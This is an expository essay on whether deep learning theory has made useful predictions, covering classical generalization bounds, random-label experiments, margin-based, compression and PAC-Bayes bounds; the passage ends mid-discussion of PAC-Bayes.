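# The predictive record of deep learning theory and its use to practitioners

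## What would count as a useful prediction

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. Engineers write down a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Researchers in deep learning theory try to explain mathematically how the tuning proceeds and why the tuned network also works on new data. The field dates to the middle of the last century and has produced many theorems, but it is less clear whether people who train networks have learned anything from it that experiments had not already shown them. Even advocates of the theory, such as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that engineers still rely on methods they found largely by trial and error, and that theory has little part in daily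 practice.

The question matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because some researchers in the field must choose which kind of theory to work on. The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* favours studying neural networks over agent foundations, which is research on idealized agents that assumes little about how real AI systems are built. The strength of that case depends partly on what the study of neural networks has produced so far.

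### A network small enough to follow

Suppose someone takes ten temperature readings over a day and wants a function that gives the rise in temperature, in degrees, *x* hours after dawn. A small neural network for the job looks like this:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\; w_i x + b_i)$$

Each term in the sum is a neuron. Its inner part, max(0, *w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ), is zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other, so the graph of the whole network is a chain of straight pieces with at most *m* bends. The numbers *a*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *c* are the network's 3*m* + 1 parameters. The *m* neurons form a hidden layer, and *m* is its width. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into another, and its depth is the number of layers. Large language models have other components and hundreds of billions of parameters, but they are also compositions of simple functions like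 these.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This is the loss, here the average squared difference between the network's output and the readings. The parameters start as random numbers (the initialization), and gradient descent then improves them step by step. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

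$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, *L* for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A single training step, worked by hand, shows how strongly the result depends on the learning rate η. Take a single neuron with *a* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, and a single reading of 3 degrees after 2 hours. The network outputs 1, so the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slopes are −8 for *a*, −4 for *w*, −2 for *b* and −4 for *c*. With a learning rate of 0.01, the output rises to about 1.26 and the loss falls to about 3.0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the output overshoots to 9.2 and the loss rises to about 38.

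Hyperparameters are settings that somebody chooses before training starts. They include the learning rate, the network's width and depth, the scale of the initial random numbers, and the batch size, which is the number of examples that go into each gradient. With a batch of two readings instead of all ten, each step takes less computation but is noisier, and the method becomes *stochastic* gradient descent. Another hyperparameter is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small parameters. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that practitioners often choose all these by extensive search, manual tuning and intuition. A search takes seconds for the temperature network, but nobody can afford a full-size search for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once, so a theory that predicted good settings would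 be obviously useful there.

The training error is the average error on the ten readings. The test error is the error on temperatures from other moments of the same day, which were not used in training. Generalization means achieving a low test error, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two errors.

That gap can be large. The essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights that can fit any *n* data points with *d* inputs each, whatever the labels. For ten readings with one input each, that is 21 weights. A temperature network of width 100 has 301 parameters, so it is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Infinitely many settings of those parameters produce curves that pass through all ten readings. Some of these curves are sensible and others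 swing wildly between readings, but they can't be distinguished by training error because it is zero for all of them. Much of deep learning theory is about why gradient descent tends to find a sensible curve.

Part of the answer may lie in whether training moves the bends. At initialization, neuron *i* has its bend at a random place, *x* = −*b*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ. Training might move the bends to the hours at which the temperature turns. Or it might leave them almost where they were and fit the readings by adjusting the output weights *a*ᵢ, which is close to ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of shapes. The first kind of change, in the network's internal representations, is called feature learning. Researchers dispute the exact definition, but Simon and colleagues report agreement that, at minimum, the hidden neurons' outputs for a given input must differ from what they were at initialization.

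Some theories treat learning as Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that doesn't yet reflect any data. The distribution used for random initialization could serve as one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior by multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting assigns to the data, and rescaling so that the results sum to one. For the temperature network, the posterior would spread over many curves that pass near the ten readings, whereas gradient descent produces just one.

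A power law is a relation of the form *L* = *C N*^(−α), which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 0.1, every tenfold increase in *N* cuts *L* by about a fifth. The loss of large networks falls roughly as a power law as their size, data or computing budget grows, a regularity known as a scaling law.

### Predictions, retrodictions and empirical laws

Deep learning theorists have a great advantage over most scientists because nothing in their system is hidden. The update rule is known exactly, and a computer can record every parameter at every step. Simon and colleagues describe the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. The same openness also makes experiments easy to run, so experimenters have often seen a phenomenon before anyone derived it. Nguyen describes the usual approach as exploratory, with researchers starting from a setup that works, varying it,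 and seeing what happens. Few start from a theoretical claim and test it. Crediting the theory with a prediction therefore requires checking that the prediction came before the observation.

An advance prediction is a theoretical claim stated before the experiment that confirms or refutes it. In a relatively clean example from physics, Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, implied that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and measurements by two British expeditions during the 1919 eclipse supported that figure. One set of images from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict the theory, but the astronomers discarded it because they concluded that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Philosophers still argue about whether that was justified. A prediction's date must also be the date of the version being tested, since Einstein had published an earlier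 value in 1911, based on an incomplete theory, that was wrong.

The same theory also accounted for a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had measured the drift long before, and Newtonian mechanics did not straightforwardly explain it. This was a retrodiction, meaning that the theory was used to derive something already observed.

An empirical law is a regularity that someone finds by fitting measurements, with or without a theory to explain it. Kepler worked out from astronomical records that planets move in ellipses, decades before Newton derived the ellipses from gravity. Simon and colleagues list the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and Planck among those that physicists and chemists measured first and explained later, and they expect deep learning to develop the same way.

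Empirical laws can forecast very well, as Kepler's laws do for the position of Mars, so Nguyen's definition of predictability covers both deduction from mathematics and extrapolation from an observed pattern. The difference may hardly matter to a practitioner, but it matters a good deal when judging theory, because the credit for a successful extrapolation belongs to whoever made the measurements.

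### Four tests

Each framework in deep learning theory can face the same four questions.

1. Did somebody make the claim before the experiment?
2. Was the claim free of constants fitted to the result?
3. Did it hold in realistic networks?
4. Did practitioners change what they did because of it?

Philosophers have disagreed for nearly two centuries about whether it matters that a prediction was made before the result was known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant. Keynes later sided with Mill. He held that a hypothesis is supported by the data and any independent reason for proposing it, and that it makes no difference whether the hypothesis or the data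 came first.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that it does matter whether a claim was made before the facts were known. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes them down as a "theory", and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred outcomes before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction far more, and Maher explains that the run of successes is evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that if the 99 tosses simply alternate between tails and heads, the two people seem about equally credible, because anyone can see the pattern. The date of a claim therefore seems to matter most when the claim is intricate enough that its maker could have tailored it to the facts.

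The main worry is that a theory was tailored to fit the evidence, which is why the question about fitted constants is separate from the question about dates. According to the survey *State of the field*, by 2013 philosophers mostly considered a prediction "novel" if the theorist had not used the evidence in building the theory, even if the evidence was already known. The drift of Mercury's orbit meets that standard because Einstein did not use it to construct general relativity, although it was already well known in 1915.

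John Worrall's version of the idea applies easily to machine learning. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass the light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and compute the wavelength from them. With that wavelength, the theory is bound to fit those fringes, so the fit supports it only if there is separate reason to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that is evidence for the theory. Similarly, when a formula for a network's loss has three adjustable constants, its fit to the curve used to set them is weak evidence for the formula. It is much stronger evidence if the formula, with the same constants, also fits the loss of a model a hundred times larger.

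Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober trace the danger to overfitting. The temperature network, with its 301 parameters, can fit any ten readings, and a theorist with enough free constants has the same problem. But evidence can still support a hypothesis that was fitted to it, as Colin Howson shows with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone who draws many tickets, replacing each one, and then estimates the proportion that are black has built the hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it strongly. This works because nobody doubts the model of the urn, whereas models of neural networks are usually in dispute.

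A retrodiction can thus be strong evidence that a theory is true. But it is not news to an engineer who has already seen the effect, which is a reason to check whether the prediction or the observation came first when judging a theory's usefulness, whatever philosophers decide about confirmation.

Theorists usually prove results about simplified networks, so whether those results hold in realistic ones is a separate question. *Position* (2026) criticizes recent work for often relying on stylized models and limiting cases far from the systems at the frontier. Results about limiting cases can still describe real systems. Simon and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes a real container of gas quite accurately. But researchers still need to test a theorem about infinitely wide networks on finite ones, preferably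 with the data and training methods that people use in practice.

Experimental findings need the same check. In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data early, but its accuracy on test data jumps much later. Researchers have proposed many explanations. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the effect appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, weakens as the dataset grows, and has not been found in realistic settings, despite attempts to observe it there. Experimenters have had to inflate the scale of the initial parameters to produce it on other kinds of data. A correct explanation of grokking could still be worth having, and Jeffares and van der Schaar think such oddities are good places to test broader theories. But the explanation would not by itself solve a problem that practitioners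 have.

The question about practice is the hardest for a theory to pass and the easiest to fudge, because engineers may have found by trial the same rule that the theory recommends. The best evidence is a record of someone who trained a network differently and gave the theory as the reason. This is a demanding standard for a young science. Simon and colleagues observe that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than engines, so a theory that nobody uses today may still become useful. Academic attention is poor evidence of use. By June 2025 the papers that introduced grokking, double descent (a second fall in test error as networks grow) and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations between them, but Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that none of the three is much of a concern in real applications.

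The lottery ticket hypothesis shows that a prediction can be largely correct and still have little practical use. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019 that every large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone. Later experiments and proofs have largely supported this. If engineers could identify the small network in advance, they could save most of the cost of training. But the known way to find it is to train the large network, remove the parameters that matter least, and reset the rest to their initial values, so engineers have already paid for the training they hoped to avoid. The idea influenced later methods for compressing networks, but it did not make training cheaper, and by 2023 Frankle was advising researchers to work on something else.

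## Classical generalization bounds and why they failed for large networks

Until about 2016, most deep learning theory extended statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. Its main results are generalization bounds, theorems that set upper limits on the generalization gap. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the central one in 1971, decades before anyone trained a network with a million parameters.

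### From one classifier to a whole class

The theory assumes that training examples and future examples come independently from the same unknown source. Suppose that somebody has fixed a classifier, a rule that assigns labels to inputs, before seeing any data. Measuring its error on *n* random examples is then like polling *n* random voters, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of the poll. With probability at least 1 − δ,

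$$|\text{true error} - \text{measured error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has 50,000 training images. For that many images, the formula gives 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Training spoils the poll because it chooses the classifier after seeing the examples. If 10,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about ten of them will get every toss right, and nobody should bet on their next guess. Uniform convergence deals with this by covering every classifier that training could have chosen. It is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training error and true error are close for all the classifiers in a class at once. If the class contains *M* classifiers, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most *M* times the chance for a single one, so the bound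 becomes

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Classical bounds generally limit the gap between training and test error to roughly the square root of the ratio of complexity to sample size. They differ mainly in how they measure complexity.

When the parameters are real numbers, the class is infinite and counting its classifiers doesn't work, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted points instead. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of binary classifiers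 has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to VC dimension. The curves sin(α*x*), for example, have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for networks of the max(0, ·) neurons described earlier, the largest possible VC dimension with *P* parameters and *k* layers is about *P k* log *P*, up to a constant factor.

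Rademacher complexity measures a similar flexibility on the training inputs themselves. Give each input *x*ᵢ a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Find the classifier *h* in the class *H* that agrees best with these meaningless labels, record its agreement, and average over many rounds of tossing:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \left[ \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i) \right]$$

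A class with only one classifier scores 0, because a single classifier agrees with coin tosses half the time on average. A class that can fit any labels scores 1. The generalization gap is at most a small constant times the class's score, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√*n*.

Sterkenburg and colleagues use these theorems to advise anyone who wants a guarantee to choose a simple class or, with a complex one, to give up some fit to the training data for simplicity. Weight decay, for example, does the latter. It is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

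### A ceiling of several hundred percent

One of the networks in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, was a small version of the Inception image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Assume, generously, that its VC dimension is no larger than its number of parameters. Leaving out constants, the bound is then

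$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}649{,}402}{50{,}000}} \approx 5.7$$

This means that test error exceeds training error by at most 570 percentage points. Counting classifiers gives a looser bound. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the class has 2 to the power of 52.8 million members, and the formula with ln *M* allows a gap of about 1,900 points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so both bounds are vacuous. Reducing the smaller one to 10 points would take about 165 million images. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 14 points without regularization and 11 with it.

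These bounds are still true. A low VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data, but a network can do well on a particular kind of data without that guarantee. The belief that an overparameterized network *will* do badly on new data came from statistical experience rather than from the theorem. In 2016 theorists reasonably hoped that the bounds could be made useful for large networks. Gradient descent might reach only a small and simple part of the class, and the correct complexity term in the formula would then be much lower.

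### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this hope by training ordinary networks on data with nothing to learn. On CIFAR-10 they used the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (an earlier image classifier), and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 neurons. In some runs they gave each image's label a chosen probability of being replaced by a random class. In others they kept the labels but either shuffled the pixels, using the same shuffle for every image or a different one for each, or replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

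The networks fitted the training data in all these conditions. The table gives results without regularization, in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
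| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

The networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new images, since guessing at random among ten classes also gives 10% accuracy. Fitting those labels was not especially hard. With the same learning rate and other hyperparameters, training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The networks started fitting noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of trucks do. When only some of the labels were random, training error still fell to zero, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever real pattern remained and memorized the rest.

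The result nearly held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. After the experimenters randomized the labels, a full-size Inception network learned 95.20% of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing would give.

Regularization was the other candidate explanation, since it might confine training to simple networks. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without it. With true labels, the small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy using weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% using neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% with all regularizers to 59.80% with none, and randomly altering the training images was enough by itself to raise accuracy to 72.95%. An 18-point drop would matter a great deal to an engineer, but a network that classifies 60% of images correctly among 1,000 classes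 is still generalizing. Regularization also didn't reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, the small Inception network still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorization needs surprisingly few parameters. Their construction is the network with 2*n* + *d* weights mentioned earlier:

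$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(0,\; a \cdot z - b_j)$$

The *d* weights in *a* project each input *z* onto a line, and *a* can be chosen so that every training input projects to a different point. With the inputs numbered from left to right and each bend *b*ⱼ placed just to the left of input *j*, neuron *j* outputs zero for every earlier input. So *w*₁ can be set to give the first input its label, *w*₂ to correct the second without changing the first, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network, are enough to fit any labelling of the training set. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that gradient descent finds such weights in practice.

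### What the experiment ruled out

Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training method must have the same value for true labels as for random ones, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels. The gap with random labels was about 90 points, so the bound must be at least that large for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14 points.

This argument shows that VC dimension can't give a useful generalization bound for networks of this kind. The same is true of the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels and so must be close to 1. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. Researchers had hoped to show that a short run of stochastic gradient descent keeps this change small, but uniform stability fails too because it is a worst case over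 all datasets, including randomly labelled ones.

Noisy data create a further difficulty, which Sterkenburg and colleagues take from work by Mikhail Belkin. If 10% of labels are randomly wrong, in new data as well as training data, no classifier can have a true error below 10%. A network that fits its training data perfectly will therefore have a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its true error, however much data it gets. A bound on this gap that shrinks towards zero with more data cannot hold for such a network.

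Zhang and colleagues did not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained weights, since these can differ between real and random labels. In the 1990s Peter Bartlett had already proved a bound that depended on the size of the weights rather than their number, though it did not cover networks of max(0, ·) neurons. Zhang and colleagues were cautious about using the size of the weights alone to predict test error. Using a linear method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found that preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution (the overall size of its weights) from 220 to 390 while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

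### Bounds computed from the trained network

Seven months later, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) presented a bound of this kind that combines a trained classifier's margins with the spectral norms of its layers. The margin on an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If each score can change by at most 5 per unit of movement and the margin is 10, the input has to move at least one unit before the predicted label changes.

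Neither quantity is informative alone. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing a single prediction, but it also doubles that layer's spectral norm, so the ratio stays the same. In simplified form, the theorem is that, with high probability,

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \big(\text{share of training examples with margin} \le \gamma\big) \;+\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

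$$R = \left(\prod_{i} s_i\right)\left(\sum_{i} \left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

Here *B* is the typical length of an input, *s*ᵢ is the spectral norm of layer *i*, and *b*ᵢ measures how far that layer's weights are from a reference matrix chosen beforehand, such as the zero matrix. The symbol Õ hides constants, logarithms and a small term for the confidence level. Users of the bound can choose γ. The number of parameters appears only inside a logarithm.

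Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and tracked the gap between test and training error. Margins divided by *R* were clearly smaller for random labels, so the bound could distinguish the two cases, which the classical measures could not. These normalized margins were larger on MNIST, an easy dataset, than on CIFAR-10. Weight decay did not visibly change the normalized margins. The theorem applies to any network with large margins, but Bartlett and his co-authors had no proof that gradient descent finds one. A month later, Behnam Neyshabur and three co-authors derived a similar bound by a different method in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017).

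Separating true labels from random ones is an easy test, and of little use to a practitioner, who would want to know which of several networks trained on real data will generalize best. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) evaluated more than 40 complexity measures on this task. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven hyperparameters including width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and tested whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps.

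A measure can easily pass a naive ranking test by accident. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked only depth would get a rank correlation of 0.362, on a scale from −1 to 1. They therefore compared networks that differed in one hyperparameter at a time and averaged the results, which cut that measure's score to 0.11. On this stricter test, a bound built on the product of spectral norms, much like the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, had a strong negative correlation with the generalization gap, so networks that should have generalized worse according to the bound tended to generalize better.

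Measures of sharpness, meaning how much a small change to the parameters raises the training loss, did best overall. But two that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). A score of 0.4 means ordering about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

### Bounds that grow with more data

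More training data usually lowers test error, so a good bound should fall as *n* rises. A factor of 1/√*n* makes the bound fall only if the other quantities in the formula don't grow enough to offset it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether those quantities grow with *n*. They trained networks five layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide on MNIST subsets of different sizes, with a batch size of 1, and stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

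As the number of training examples *n* grew, test error fell roughly as *n*^(−0.43), but the 2017 bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68. The bounds rose because the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to *n*, which more than cancelled their 1/√*n* factor. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8. The older bounds based on VC dimension, though loose, do shrink as data accumulate, so replacing the parameter count with norms of the trained weights made the bounds worse in this respect.

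The size of the effect depends on the setting. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as *n*^(−0.23), though test error fell faster, as *n*^(−0.44). With a single very wide hidden layer, the bounds were almost flat. When Nagarajan and Kolter raised γ to the median training margin, the bounds still grew as *n*^0.48, and the guarantee was useless anyway because half the training examples then counted as errors. Smaller batches slightly lowered test error but raised the bounds by orders of magnitude.

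### A case where every such bound must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter addressed the possibility that a better norm would fix these problems by building an example in which no version of ordinary uniform convergence can work, whichever class is chosen.

Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal part is 2*y*u, where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√*n*. The noise part ξ has *D* coordinates, each an independent Gaussian number with variance 32/*D*, so its squared length is about 32 however large *D* is. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step with learning rate 1, which simply adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

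$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2n\,u, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \xi_i$$

The classifier is right about an example when its output times the label is positive. On a new example, the signal contributes 2*n*u · 2u = 4 to this product. The noise contribution averages zero, because the new noise is independent of the training noise, and has a standard deviation of 32√(*n*/*D*). With 1,000 examples and ten million noise coordinates, this standard deviation is 0.32, so the signal practically always outweighs the noise and test error is negligible.

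On a training example, the signal again contributes 4, but the weights now also contain a copy of that example's own noise, which contributes its squared length, 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the sign of each training example's noise and keep its signal and label, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier therefore misclassifies all of these flipped examples, even though it classifies almost all other examples correctly.

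Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so the flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence guarantee may exclude a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. At most an equal fraction have flipped partners that are excluded, so many datasets remain along with their partners. In each such pair, the classifier trained on the original has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the flipped dataset. A bound on the difference between these errors must therefore allow nearly 100 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. This holds even if the class includes only the classifiers that the training method produces, all of which generalize well.

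The second example used a real network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, the rate theorists hope for. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the nearest spot on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new dataset was again as probable as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Near each training point, the boundary between the two predicted classes bulged enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. New random points almost never land in these bulges. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but intricate on a tiny one, and that this intricacy makes the bounds useless without hurting generalization.

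They concede on the blog of their research group, Locus Lab, that the sphere example is fragile. If the spheres are farther apart, if training stops early, or if there is enough data, the network may classify the moved points correctly and the failure disappears. They reply that the bound in their proof can use complete information about the source of the data, which real bounds cannot, so real ones should fail more easily. That is plausible, but they have not proved it for networks trained on photographs. The proof also does not rule out successful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, and it does not conflict with the non-vacuous bounds that other researchers have obtained for networks they compressed or perturbed with noise after training.

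One-sided bounds are a larger exception. In both examples the classifier has a high error on a peculiar dataset and a low true error. That gap is harmless, because the danger in practice is a low training error with a high true error. Neither example rules out a bound that limits only the second kind of gap, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. They object that all existing techniques control both kinds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form. The result therefore rules out the main tool theorists had in 2019 as a complete explanation, but not every possible generalization bound.

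### The classical theory against the four tests

The theorems came long before the experiments, but an upper bound of 570 points is compatible with any result, so the small gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured could neither confirm nor refute it. The informal expectation that overparameterized networks would overfit was an advance prediction, and it was wrong for the networks that people use. The 2017 bounds separated true from random labels, but this was close to a retrodiction because Zhang and colleagues had already published the contrast that the bounds had to capture. Other researchers found that, in important cases, the bounds got the direction of the effects of network design and dataset size wrong.

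The theory does very well at avoiding fitted constants, since nobody tuned the 1971 theorem to any dataset. But a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data has to allow for the worst one, which is much of the reason it is so loose. The bounds do hold for realistic networks, but they are vacuous.

Sterkenburg and colleagues, following a standard textbook on deep learning, report that designers of learning algorithms do not use classical generalization bounds directly, and that the theory served more to justify habits such as regularization. Engineers kept weight decay because it often helps, but they ignored the advice to keep the model class simple.

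Practitioners do rely on one part of the theory, the inequality for a classifier fixed in advance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images held out from training. If nobody has adjusted a network in response to those images, the inequality puts its true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error at 95% confidence, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

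## Attempts to repair the bounds

The classical bounds treat every classifier that a network could represent alike. Theorists can instead weight the classifiers before seeing any data, giving each classifier *h* a prior weight *P*(*h*) so that the weights sum to at most one. The earlier derivation split the permitted failure probability δ equally among *M* classifiers. If *h* gets the share *P*(*h*)δ, the same argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

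$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

With equal weights, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is ln *M*. With unequal weights, a classifier with a large weight has a tight bound even if the class is enormous. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that the weights don't have to be realistic or play any part in training, and that a poor choice only makes the bound loose.

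### Short descriptions

A compression bound gives the largest weights to classifiers that can be stored in a short file. If a coding scheme fixed in advance describes *h* in *C* bits, then ln(1/*P*(*h*)) can be as low as *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C*. There are only 2 to the power *C* files of that length, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit far more than *C* yes-or-no labels by chance. A network is therefore very likely to generalize if it has a low training error and can be described in far fewer bits than there are training labels.

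Suppose that a network misclassifies 2% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fits in a file of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The description contributes 8,000 × 0.693 + 2 ln 8,000 ≈ 5,563, and 95% confidence adds 3. The true error is then at most

$$2\% + \sqrt{\frac{5{,}566}{100{,}000}} \approx 2\% + 23.6\% = 25.6\%$$

Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so this guarantee is informative. The formula also correctly gives no guarantee for random labels. Random ten-way labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits, and no file that reproduces them all can be much shorter. The permitted gap is therefore about 107 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

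The difficulty is making the file small enough. At one bit for each of its 1.6 million parameters, the small Inception network would still have a permitted gap of 338 points. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a way to use far less than one bit per parameter. They restrict training to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A w$$

where θ₀ is the random initialization, *A* is a fixed random matrix and *w* is a short list of numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. A random seed is enough to regenerate θ₀ and *A*, so the file needs little more than a coarsely rounded *w*. According to Wilson, Lotfi and other co-authors used compression in 2022 to bound the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%. That guarantee is for a network trained in compressed form.

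### From one network to a distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow the weights to be vague instead of short. They compare two probability distributions over parameter settings, a prior *P* fixed before seeing the data and a posterior *Q* chosen afterwards. Any *Q* is allowed, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$e(Q) \le \hat{e}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

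The left side is the average true error of networks drawn from *Q*, and ê(*Q*) is their average training error. The penalty KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over draws from *Q*. It is zero if the data did not change the distribution, and it grows as *Q* becomes narrower than *P* or moves away from it. The remaining term is small.

For a single Gaussian weight whose mean has not moved, the penalty is zero if the weight tolerates as much noise as the prior contains, and about 4.1 if it must be accurate to a hundredth of the prior's spread. A million weights that precise would make the bound useless for any ordinary dataset. The bound can be tight only if most weights tolerate a lot of noise, which means the network lies in a wide, flat region of low loss.

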